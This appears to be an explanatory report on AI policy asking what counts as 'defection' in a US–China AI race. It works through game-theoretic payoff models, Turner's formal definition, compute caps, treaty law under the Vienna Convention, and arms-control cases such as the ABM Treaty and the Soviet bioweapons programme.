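# What counts as defection in an AI race: broken agreements and ordinary development

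## The AI race, the games used to model it and the agreements proposed

In arguments over AI policy, one state or company accuses another of "defection" when it believes the other pushed ahead with AI where it should have held back. The word comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, but it has no settled meaning in AI policy. This matters because proposals to slow or limit AI development fail if someone cheats, and governments that disagree about what counts as cheating will find it hard to respond.

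A government that has accepted a cap on the size of AI training runs breaks a promise if it secretly carries out a larger one. Three other acts can also bring more capable AI closer and alarm a rival, but they break no promise: a government that has accepted no cap gives research grants to its AI laboratories, another loosens the safety rules that its own companies must follow, and a company buys a larger cluster, a set of specialised chips that work together to train AI models.

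Only the secret run therefore counts as defection if the word means breach of an accepted rule, but all four acts may count if it means private gain at the group's expense. Under a third definition, defection is an advance that shifts power before others can respond, so the size of the grant or the cluster matters, as does how quickly a rival could match it. The neutral term for the grant, the looser rules and the cluster is ordinary development, meaning AI research, investment, regulation and deployment that no accepted rule forbids.

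### Who is racing, and for what

States and companies both take part in the AI race, for partly different reasons. The United States and China each regard superior AI models as important for military and technological leadership, according to *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Companies compete for customers, investors, researchers and the prestige of having the best model.

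The two contests overlap. Private companies train most of the leading American models, while the government decides which chips may cross the border and which rules apply at home. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treated the companies' lead as a national asset in November 2026, when he said that American laboratories had to keep it as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Reuters reports the remark in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by the American broadcaster VOA, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. That makes restraint awkward to negotiate, because the United States could lose its lead by stopping, while China might catch up if it continues.

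### Two games and one table

Game theorists describe such a situation by its players, the strategies open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes by each player's preferences. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet when both defect they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In the usual story, as told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor tempts two suspects in separate cells to confess. In the stag hunt, which some writers call a trust dilemma, two hunters can bring down a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone, so each should hunt stag only if confident that the other will too. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the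 prisoner's dilemma, while the stag hunt has two, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Doubt about the partner keeps the hunters from the better equilibrium, in which both hunt stag.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, assigns payoffs to a race between two countries that can each pause or advance their AI programmes. The payoffs are illustrative, and this report uses them as its running example from here on. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the country in the row and the second is the payoff to its rival.

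| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the rival pauses, the country gets 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by advancing. If the rival advances, the country gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. Advancing is better in both cases, so game theorists call it a strictly dominant strategy. The rival faces the same numbers, so both countries advance and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by pausing. Neither country can do better by switching to pausing alone, because it would drop to 0.6 while the other advanced.

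The numbers follow from a handful of assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and sole strategic control at a further 4, and the two share control equally if both pause or both advance. A catastrophe would wipe out both values. Its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Active development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs are then:

- mutual pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
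- mutual advance: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- advancing alone: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- pausing alone: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan states that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the result depends heavily on them. If control is worth less than twice as much as survival, pausing is the better choice under the same formulas, whatever the rival does. The full dilemma appears only when control is worth more than about 2.7 times as much as survival. So a person could deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma because they think sole control is worth less to a government than Gan assumes, or that an unanswered advance is more dangerous. They need not think governments are irrational or naive.

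Lowering the payoff for advancing alone from 3.2 to 2.0, with everything else in the table unchanged, would turn the game into a stag hunt. Each government would then do best to pause if its rival pauses and to advance if its rival advances. Its choice would depend on what it expects the rival to do, and with these numbers it should pause if it puts the chance that the rival will pause above 4 in 9, or about 44%. In the original table, advancing is the better choice whatever a government believes about its rival. Lowering the reward for a secret advance enough therefore removes the temptation to defect, but each government must still decide whether to trust its rival to pause. Strong enough monitoring has this effect in Gan's model, where mutual advance also remains an equilibrium.

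Two features of these games require care when people apply them to real governments. First, "defect" is the name of a move, and making that move does not necessarily break a promise. The suspects in the story made none, and a country that advances in Gan's table breaks none unless there is also an agreement to pause. Second, the games are very simple. Gan's covers a single round of decisions and treats each country as one player. Real governments meet repeatedly, and a player who expects further rounds can reward or punish what the other did earlier. Governments also do not choose every training run that their companies carry out.

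### What the proposed agreements would restrict

A pause is a commitment to stop advancing AI capability for a time, usually while safety research continues. Gan uses the example of Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all important cognitive tasks). They stop frontier development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. A pause need not stop everything that contributes to AI. In the version Gan models, both countries halt capability research but their stock of computing power keeps growing, so a company that buys a larger cluster would not break the agreement.

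A compute cap limits how much computation a developer may use to train an AI system. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their working speed and by the time they run. If 10,000 chips each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days, the run uses about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Draft treaties set the cap at a specific figure. A cap is attractive because an inspector who knows how many chips a country has can work out the largest run those chips could complete in a given time. Its weakness is that computation is only a proxy for capability, so a developer with better methods can get a stronger model out of the same number of operations.

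Verification means collecting and assessing evidence of whether the parties are keeping an agreement. Under Plan A, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is open to scrutiny. Gan cites earlier agreements among rivals, including the American and Soviet limits on strategic arms and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, and notes that each relied on terms the parties could check. An American assessment of the strategic arms treaty START, which Gan also cites, distinguished three tasks: gathering information, judging how much a given piece of cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. Counting chips provides information, but it doesn't establish whether a discrepancy is serious or whether the other side can still respond.

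Companies have made promises too, though a voluntary pledge by one company is a much looser instrument than a treaty with inspectors.

### The United States and China in December 2026

No agreement known to be in force between the United States and China limits frontier development, the work on the most capable AI models. The two governments have started a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Officials held the first round in September 2026 within the existing trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month.

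In its account of that summit, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The White House described the outcome similarly but wrote "super intelligence" instead of "AI". American officials now use that phrase for AI in general, so their "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation about superintelligence in the sense defined above.

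Bessent set out what Washington expected from the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he spoke of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and of a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working yet. None of these measures obliges either government to train smaller models or build fewer data centres. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. This is a trade site's interpretation, not an official text, but it is consistent with what both governments have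 published.

Even the duty to report is still vague, because neither government has publicly defined an "incident". Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites in the other country without authorisation. If the governments agree written terms for the channel, failing to report such an event could become a breach. A secret training run of any size would not be a breach unless the terms went well beyond what either side has described.

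Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and that Washington had not yet issued its own account. Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

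Bessent added that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This is the closest the talks have come to a substantive rule, but it covers only the use of AI, not its development. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

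The next round of the dialogue was due in November. The Taiwanese news site UDN gave the date as the 27th in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and a Caixin opinion article of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed the meeting as planned for that month. In early December it was unclear whether the delegations had met. A treaty seems unlikely either way. Before the Shenzhen summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times.

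Accusations of bad faith have begun before any treaty exists. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批* reports that on 1 December China's commerce ministry listed American rules on remote computing and advanced semiconductors among measures that it said depart from the important consensus between the two presidents. In UDN's account, the ministry did not identify any provision that the chip rules violate. Also on 1 December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied that the United States was "pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

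## First view: defection is private gain at the group's expense

A country that speeds up its AI work keeps the benefit of being ahead, while much of the added danger falls on its rival and everyone else. On the first view, this is defection even if no one has promised to hold back.

The strongest support for this view comes from work on how a race could harm even the winner. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that usually motivate a race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these assumptions make the race a threat to the states that run it. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. A system able to overpower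 a great power's army would also endanger its makers if they lost control of it, and racing gives them less time to learn how to control it. If they do keep control, a handful of people gain the same advantage over their own country, and liberal democracy may not survive.

None of these harms depends on a treaty, but the argument is conditional. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and a reader who doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage can also doubt that a race would be this dangerous.

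*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had earlier presented a small model of one part of the problem, in which teams sacrifice safety for speed. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI works safely instead of causing a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

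If no team knows how capable anyone is, each of n teams takes precautions of µ/(e × n) in equilibrium, up to the maximum of 1. With µ = 1, two bitter enemies each take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If the two enemies learn each other's capabilities, their chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because the leader takes more risk when the race is close. Halving the enmity between two uninformed teams removes the risk. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, but they show how teams can create danger for themselves without breaking any promise.

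### Turner's two conditions

"Private gain at the group's expense" was an informal phrase until Alex Turner (2020), in *What counts as defection?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave it a formal definition, which he credits to Michael Dennis. The definition needs two inputs. The baseline, s, states what every player is doing before anyone departs from it. The weights, α, state how much each player's payoff counts towards the total, and none may be negative. Player i then defects by switching to action a, while everyone else keeps to the baseline, if both of these conditions hold:

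- Private gain: Pᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) > Pᵢ(s), so the player's own payoff rises.
- Social loss: Σⱼ αⱼPⱼ(a, s₋ᵢ) < Σⱼ αⱼPⱼ(s), so the weighted sum of all the payoffs falls.

Here P is a payoff and s₋ᵢ is what the other players do. If all players' payoffs are weighted equally, social loss means that the player gains less than the others lose, so it could not fully compensate them.

On this view, no one can defect against a Nash equilibrium, because by definition no player gains by departing from it alone. A Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off, is never defection, because it cannot lower the weighted sum of payoffs when the weights are non-negative. With equal weights, defection is also impossible in a game whose payoffs always add up to the same total, because one player's gain equals the others' combined loss.

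In AI policy, that last result means that someone who sees the race as a struggle over a fixed amount of power, in which one country gains exactly what the other loses, cannot also accuse the rival of defection in this sense. The accusation holds only if racing destroys something, such as both countries' chances of survival.

### Applying the definition to the shared payoffs

The table from Gan's model shows how much the baseline matters. Neither Gan nor Turner makes the following calculation, which gives the two countries equal weight.

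| Baseline | Departure | Actor's payoff | Total | Defection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | One country advances | 2.5 → 3.2 | 5.0 → 3.8 | Yes |
| Rival advances, country pauses | Country advances too | 0.6 → 1.0 | 3.8 → 2.0 | Yes |
| Both advance | One country pauses | 1.0 → 0.6 | 2.0 → 3.8 | No |

A country that leaves the joint pause gains 0.7 and its rival loses 1.9 as a result, so on this view the country defects. Under Gan's formulas, the two countries' combined payoff would fall no matter how much control was worth, because an advance only changes who holds control, while it makes catastrophe more likely and costs more than pausing.

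Once both countries are racing, neither defects by continuing, because continuing does not depart from the baseline, and neither would gain by pausing alone. This is a problem for the view, since its main appeal is that it gives grounds for condemning a race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the first of two hostile teams to cut its precautions from the maximum does defect, since it improves its own prospects and makes disaster more likely. Once both teams have cut their precautions to the equilibrium level, neither is defecting, although the danger is much greater.

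The middle row of the table is harder to accept. If the other country restarts its own programme after the rival has broken the pause, it gains 0.4 and the total drops by 1.8, so the victim defects too. This drop is larger than the 1.2 caused by the original breach. Turner also defines cooperation as keeping to a baseline despite an opportunity to defect, so the two countries are cooperating if the victim keeps pausing while the violator races ahead.

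Turner's definition cannot distinguish the victim from the violator, because it applies to one departure at a time and does not include who moved first. Comparing the final outcome with the original pause does not distinguish them either. The victim gains nothing, since it falls from 2.5 to 1.0, but the violator also ends with 1.0 and gains nothing.

This matters because the threat of retaliation often keeps rivals in line. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, includes a version of the race that lasts for many rounds. Both countries hold back unless one speeds up, after which both speed up for good. The threat can sustain restraint when the race is likely to go on for many more rounds and both countries do better in the meantime by holding back than by speeding up together. A definition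 that counts both the first acceleration and the retaliation as defection is a poor guide for a government deciding whether to carry out such a threat.

A defender of the definition can answer that payoffs should include later effects. If restarting brings the violator back to the pause, the group's total payoff may eventually rise, in which case the restart is not defection. This answer is consistent, but it makes whether the restart counts as defection depend on a forecast of how the rival will react.

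### How the verdict depends on the game

In Gan's original table, a state does better by leaving the pause. Katzke and Futerman deny that this would be true of a race to superintelligence. Given the dangers they describe, they think each state would prefer mutual restraint to racing ahead alone, and would race only if it expected the other to do so. That makes the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a state that defects alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above 1 in 9. Verification can therefore be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to cooperate.

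Turner's definition gives an odd result in this game. A state that abandons mutual restraint cuts its own payoff from 10 to 2 and the total from 20 to 2. Under this definition it has not defected, because it gained nothing from the harm it did. The definition counts only profitable harm and so leaves out reckless harm, which means that fewer acts count as defection as racing becomes more dangerous for the racer.

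On this view, mistrust can still make a state a defector. Suppose the chance of the rival cooperating really is 1 in 20. Defecting then brings the state an expected 1.05, against 0.5 for cooperating, and lowers the two states' combined expected payoff from 2.9 to 2. A state that acts on this well-founded doubt therefore counts as a defector, but one that wrecks a secure agreement by miscalculation does not.

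How well the trust dilemma fits depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with the value of winning. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, calculates when the game changes. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. A side that builds it alone gets W if it keeps control and a large negative payoff, D, if it doesn't. Building alone stops being attractive once the probability of losing control exceeds W/(W + |D|). That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size.

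The post replies to Hunter Ash, who argued that racing is unavoidable unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%", because a country that holds back cannot retaliate if its rival secretly builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it. In the post's model, the harm of losing doesn't affect the threshold, because a country deciding whether to leave a joint pause compares the pause with building alone. This seems right, but Ash's fear still bears on whether a country can trust the pause to hold, and the post concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part. Katzke and Futerman make a similar concession. In their example, a US government concerned only with survival will build a superintelligence if it sees a 10% chance of losing control of it and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not.

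Abraham and colleagues reach a similar dividing line from a different starting point. In their model, a country can develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks) at a "baseline" pace, or it can accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. Neither strategy is a pause. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x, below one half, of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is smaller, the game is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is also stable.

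Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The extra chance is worth 2. If accelerating also does 1 unit of harm to each country, the country that accelerates gains 1 overall while the two countries' combined payoff falls by 2, so accelerating is defection under Turner's definition. If the harm to each is 3, the country that accelerates ends up worse off, so accelerating is not defection. In both cases the country would be departing from ordinary development at a careful pace, which is the cooperative choice in this game.

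This model differs from Gan's on retaliation. The full shared danger arises as soon as one country accelerates, so a second country that follows changes only who is likely to win. The group's total payoff stays the same, so the second country does not defect. The payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* and in the forum post have the same feature. In Gan's table, by contrast, the second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. Abraham and colleagues list their assumption among the model's limitations and note that the game would change if the danger grew with the second racer. Whether retaliation counts as defection therefore depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger, a factual question that none of these models can settle.

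### Four worlds in one model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, fit several of these games into a single model of two countries that each race or pause. Four variables describe the situation:

- Δ, the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all).
- C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, where 1 is as bad as a safe win is good.
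- σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and so about who would win.

Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the country wins, while pausing carries none. The variables determine which of four "worlds" the countries are in. The last column below applies Turner's definition with equal weights, which Roussel and colleagues do not do.

| World | Stable outcome | Is leaving a joint pause defection? |
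|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | No, the leaver loses |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | No, the leaver loses |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Yes for the laggard, no for the frontrunner |
| Preemption | Both race | Yes for at least one country |

Under their formulas, a wider gap between the countries can be enough to turn leaving a pause into defection. Take a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) in which losing control is twice as bad as winning is good (C = 2). If the countries are level, they are in the world of Trust, and a country that leaves the pause only hurts itself. If the frontrunner is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both countries make the same choice, they are in Subversion. The laggard can then raise its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21 by leaving the pause, which cuts the total from 1.0 to 0.72.

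The assumed 15% matters just as much. Roussel and colleagues support it with surveys in which the median estimate for human extinction is around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of outcomes about as bad. In an earlier survey, the estimated risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. The 15% lies within this range, but no single survey found it. If 5% is used in their formulas instead, with the countries level and C still at 2, the countries move from Trust to Preemption, where a country gains by leaving the pause and leaving is therefore defection.

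"Pause" also has an unusual meaning in this model. It means slow and perfectly safe development rather than a halt, since one country still wins when both pause. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Root (2026) supports the paper's general point that high enough expected harm can make restraint serve a country's own interest. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

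### Whose payoffs count, and in what units

Turner's social-loss condition requires adding up different players' payoffs, which ordinary game theory avoids. Multiplying all of one country's payoffs by the same positive number changes the total but not the country's best choices or the equilibria. If we divide the rival's payoffs in Gan's table by three, a country that leaves the joint pause still gains 0.7, but its rival loses only 0.63. The total then rises, so leaving no longer counts as defection, although neither government has any reason to act differently.

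The same trick can be done by adjusting the weights on each side's payoff. Leaving the pause stops counting as defection if the leaver's payoff is weighted more than about 2.7 times as heavily as its rival's. Excusing a victim's restart this way requires weighting the victim's payoff more than 5.5 times as heavily as the violator's. That weighting would also excuse the victim if it had broken the pause first.

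Turner replies that the weights are an input, and that he is asking which acts are defections under a given weighting. He told critics that the definition is meant to describe, not to prescribe what is fair. This is a good answer for his intended use, which was to tell whether software agents in a shared environment had learned uncooperative behaviour. A researcher can put such agents' rewards on a common scale. Governments have no such scale, and Turner suggests that the weights might instead reflect a perceived social agreement or the result of bargaining. But the definition was supposed to work without a treaty, and this would make it depend on another kind of agreement. The definition is still usable where the harm is so lopsided that any plausible weighting leads to the same result.

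Disputes about fairness are harder to set aside, since each side may sincerely think the other is defecting. A freeze at today's level looks fair to the country in front, but the country behind sees it as making the gap permanent and may think it fair to catch up before stopping. Both countries could want a pause and disagree only about its terms.

One proposal avoids this problem by not adding up the players' payoffs. It counts a move as defection if the move leads to an outcome that is worse for everyone than another available outcome. Turner objected that one-sided defection in a prisoner's dilemma usually doesn't meet this definition. In Gan's table, breaking the pause doesn't meet it, because no other outcome gives the violator as much as 3.2. The other country's restart in response does count as defection, because both countries would prefer a joint pause to the joint race that results.

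Whether an act is defection also depends on who belongs to the group. In Turner's example, a spy who sells secrets benefits himself and Russia but defects against America. If two AI developers have both slowed down and one releases a better product, it defects against the pair if it gains less than its competitor loses. Adding the customers who benefit may turn the group's loss into a gain, and adding everyone who bears the risk of a more capable system may turn it back into a loss.

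## Second view: defection is breaking a rule one has accepted

On the second view, a country defects only when it breaks an obligation it has accepted. A country with no such obligation can compete hard, even recklessly, without defecting. The secret training run is therefore defection, but the research grant, the looser safety rules and the larger cluster are not.

The case for this view is that governments usually accuse a rival of defection to justify a response, such as imposing sanctions or restarting their own programme. Other countries are more likely to accept that response if the rival had agreed not to do what it did. If the rival had agreed to nothing, it can reply that both countries were only competing.

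An agreement also settles questions that the first view leaves open. Its terms set the baseline, its parties make up the group, and nobody has to weigh one country's gains against another's losses. On the second view, a violator also differs from a victim that restarts its programme in response, because treaty law can give the victim a right to do so that the violator lacked.

A drawback of this view is that two countries racing without an agreement are not defecting, even if the race endangers them both. Someone who holds this view can still call the race reckless and argue for a treaty to stop it.

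Some writers on AI agreements use the word more broadly. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a side defects if it enters an agreement and then restarts the race. The most stable agreement is the one in which defecting first adds the least to a side's chance of winning. That usage covers both a state that cheats and a state that leaves after giving proper notice. On the second view, only the state that cheats defects.

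### A test in four questions

An act is defection on this view if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Is the actor a party to the agreement?
2. Was the obligation in force for it at the time?
3. Does the obligation cover what the actor did?
4. Did the actor lack a permission or an excuse?

Suppose an agreement between countries bars its members from training any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and one country trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵. On this view, the country has defected if it had joined the agreement, the cap had taken effect and no exemption applied. It has not defected if it never joined, if it finished the run a week before the cap took effect, or if the inspectors had approved the run under an exemption for safety research. Nor would it have defected if it had used the same chips to serve customers instead of training a model.

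The first question is harder when a private company does the training, since companies are not parties to treaties between states. The third depends on how precisely the negotiators defined the forbidden work. Governments can draw on existing treaty law for the second and fourth.

### When a treaty binds, and when it stops

The main source is the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty about how treaties begin, operate and end. China is a party. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because they generally follow them as law. The convention's basic rule is that a treaty in force binds its parties, who must carry it out in good faith. A treaty creates no obligations for other states without their consent.

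A signature often isn't enough to make a state a party to a treaty, because many treaties also require ratification, and a treaty may take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified it. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids a signatory to defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", which is a much weaker duty than compliance. A country that had signed a compute cap could probably continue ordinary training runs above it until the cap took effect, since these would not stop the cap from working later. Rushing to finish the system that the treaty was meant to prevent would be harder to defend. A signatory can end the duty by making clear that it will not join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

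Once a treaty is in force, any violation is a breach, but only a material breach gives the other parties a right to suspend or end the treaty. Under Article 60, a material breach is either a rejection of the treaty that the law doesn't allow or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A late report on a small cluster would normally be an ordinary breach, while a secret run far above the cap would almost certainly be material.

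If one country materially breaches a two-country treaty, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do so together. A single party can also suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes" every party's position. The drafters wrote this last rule with disarmament treaties in mind, and it would fit an AI pause well because a member that broke the pause could threaten all the others.

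This is how the second view handles retaliation, which was a problem for the first. If the victim of a breach suspends the pause and restarts its programme, it does not defect, because it has permission under the fourth question. But a party that restarts because of a false alarm violates the agreement, even if it acted in good faith, because there was no breach to justify the suspension.

The usual procedure for suspending or ending a treaty is also too slow for AI. A state must normally notify the other parties and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. An AI agreement would need its own faster procedure, or its parties would soon be arguing about what counts as urgent. The effects of a suspension are also harder to reverse in AI than in many other fields. The convention requires parties not to obstruct a treaty's return to operation, but a model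 trained during the suspension will still exist afterwards.

Withdrawal is lawful if it follows the treaty's own terms or if all the parties agree. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party generally cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party leaving under either exception must give at least 12 months' notice. Leaving does not excuse earlier breaches, so a country that cheated for two years and then withdrew lawfully has still defected.

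### An open exit and a hidden programme

Two arms treaties from 1972 show the difference between leaving and cheating. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the threat of missile attack by terrorists or hostile states, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

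While the treaty was still in force, the Pentagon postponed some tracking tests that might have violated it. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but acknowledged that the treaty allowed it. The day after the treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, another arms treaty, which had not yet taken effect. On the second view, the United States did not defect, although a critic could still think the withdrawal made both countries less safe.

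The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union was a party from the day it took effect in 1975, but broke it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Many of them worked at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

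This case passes all four parts of the test. The convention permits work on disease agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, but that exception does not cover producing them for weapons. The Soviet government could have withdrawn from the convention on three months' notice. Instead it stayed, kept benefiting from other countries' restraint and gave them no formal warning that they might need to respond.

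The programme would have violated the same article even if the Soviet government had announced it while remaining a party. Concealment still matters, because it suggests that the violator knew the act was forbidden and takes away the other side's chance to respond.

With Gan's payoffs, a country gains from a breach only if its rival doesn't find out in time, because if the rival restarts, the violator ends up worse off than if it had kept the pause. In this model, then, a country has no reason to break the agreement openly.

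Concealment is far from conclusive evidence of intent. Governments hide military computing from foreign spies, and companies hide training methods from competitors, without breaking any agreement. Negotiators can reduce this ambiguity by making some concealment itself a breach. The ABM Treaty, for example, forbade deliberate concealment that hindered the satellites and other means each side used to check compliance.

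### Five strategies

Under the second view, a government considering an AI agreement has five distinct strategies. These are easy to conflate in a game with only two moves, cooperate and defect.

| Strategy | What the government does | Defection? |
|---|---|---|
| Never joining | Stays out and develops AI freely | No |
| Joining and complying | Accepts the rule and keeps it | No |
| Joining in order to cheat | Accepts the rule so that others hold back, then breaks it | Yes, once it breaks the rule |
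| Complying only while others do | Keeps the rule until another party breaks it | No, if the other's breach permits the response |
| Leaving openly | Gives notice, then resumes development | No, if it follows the terms |

A government that joins an agreement intending to cheat doesn't breach a cap until it exceeds it. The Vienna Convention does let a state claim that its consent to a treaty is invalid if another negotiating state obtained that consent by fraud, but it would be hard to prove what a government intended when it signed.

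The fourth strategy resembles how people behave in a simple race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. The 338 participants analysed were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient in the fullest version of the analysis implies that the odds were about 1.8 times as high.

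That finding comes from an exploratory analysis, because the data did not support the preregistered hypotheses about risk levels and attitudes to risk. The participants had also made no pledges, so they were responding to a competitor's conduct, not to a broken promise. If governments behave similarly, a single suspected breach could end an agreement that every member would have preferred to keep.

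### Models of commitment

Evolutionary game theory is one way to compare several of these strategies. Its models assume that players in a population tend to copy whoever is doing better, not that each player calculates the best move. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to study pairs of AI developers racing for a prize.

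In each round, a developer plays Safe or Unsafe. In the main example, Safe costs 1 and moves the developer forward one step, while Unsafe costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps. Each developer earns 1 that round if both play Safe and 2 if both play Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe developer earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. The prize for finishing first is 10,000, far larger than these sums. Unsafe development can also end in a disaster that destroys the risk-taker's gains.

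The probability of disaster determines whether a pair of developers does better playing Safe or Unsafe. Two Unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two Safe ones, so speed makes up for the danger only if the probability is below about 33%. Between 33% and about 78%, both would do better if both played Safe, but imitation leads the population to play Unsafe. Above 78%, Safe play spreads without intervention.

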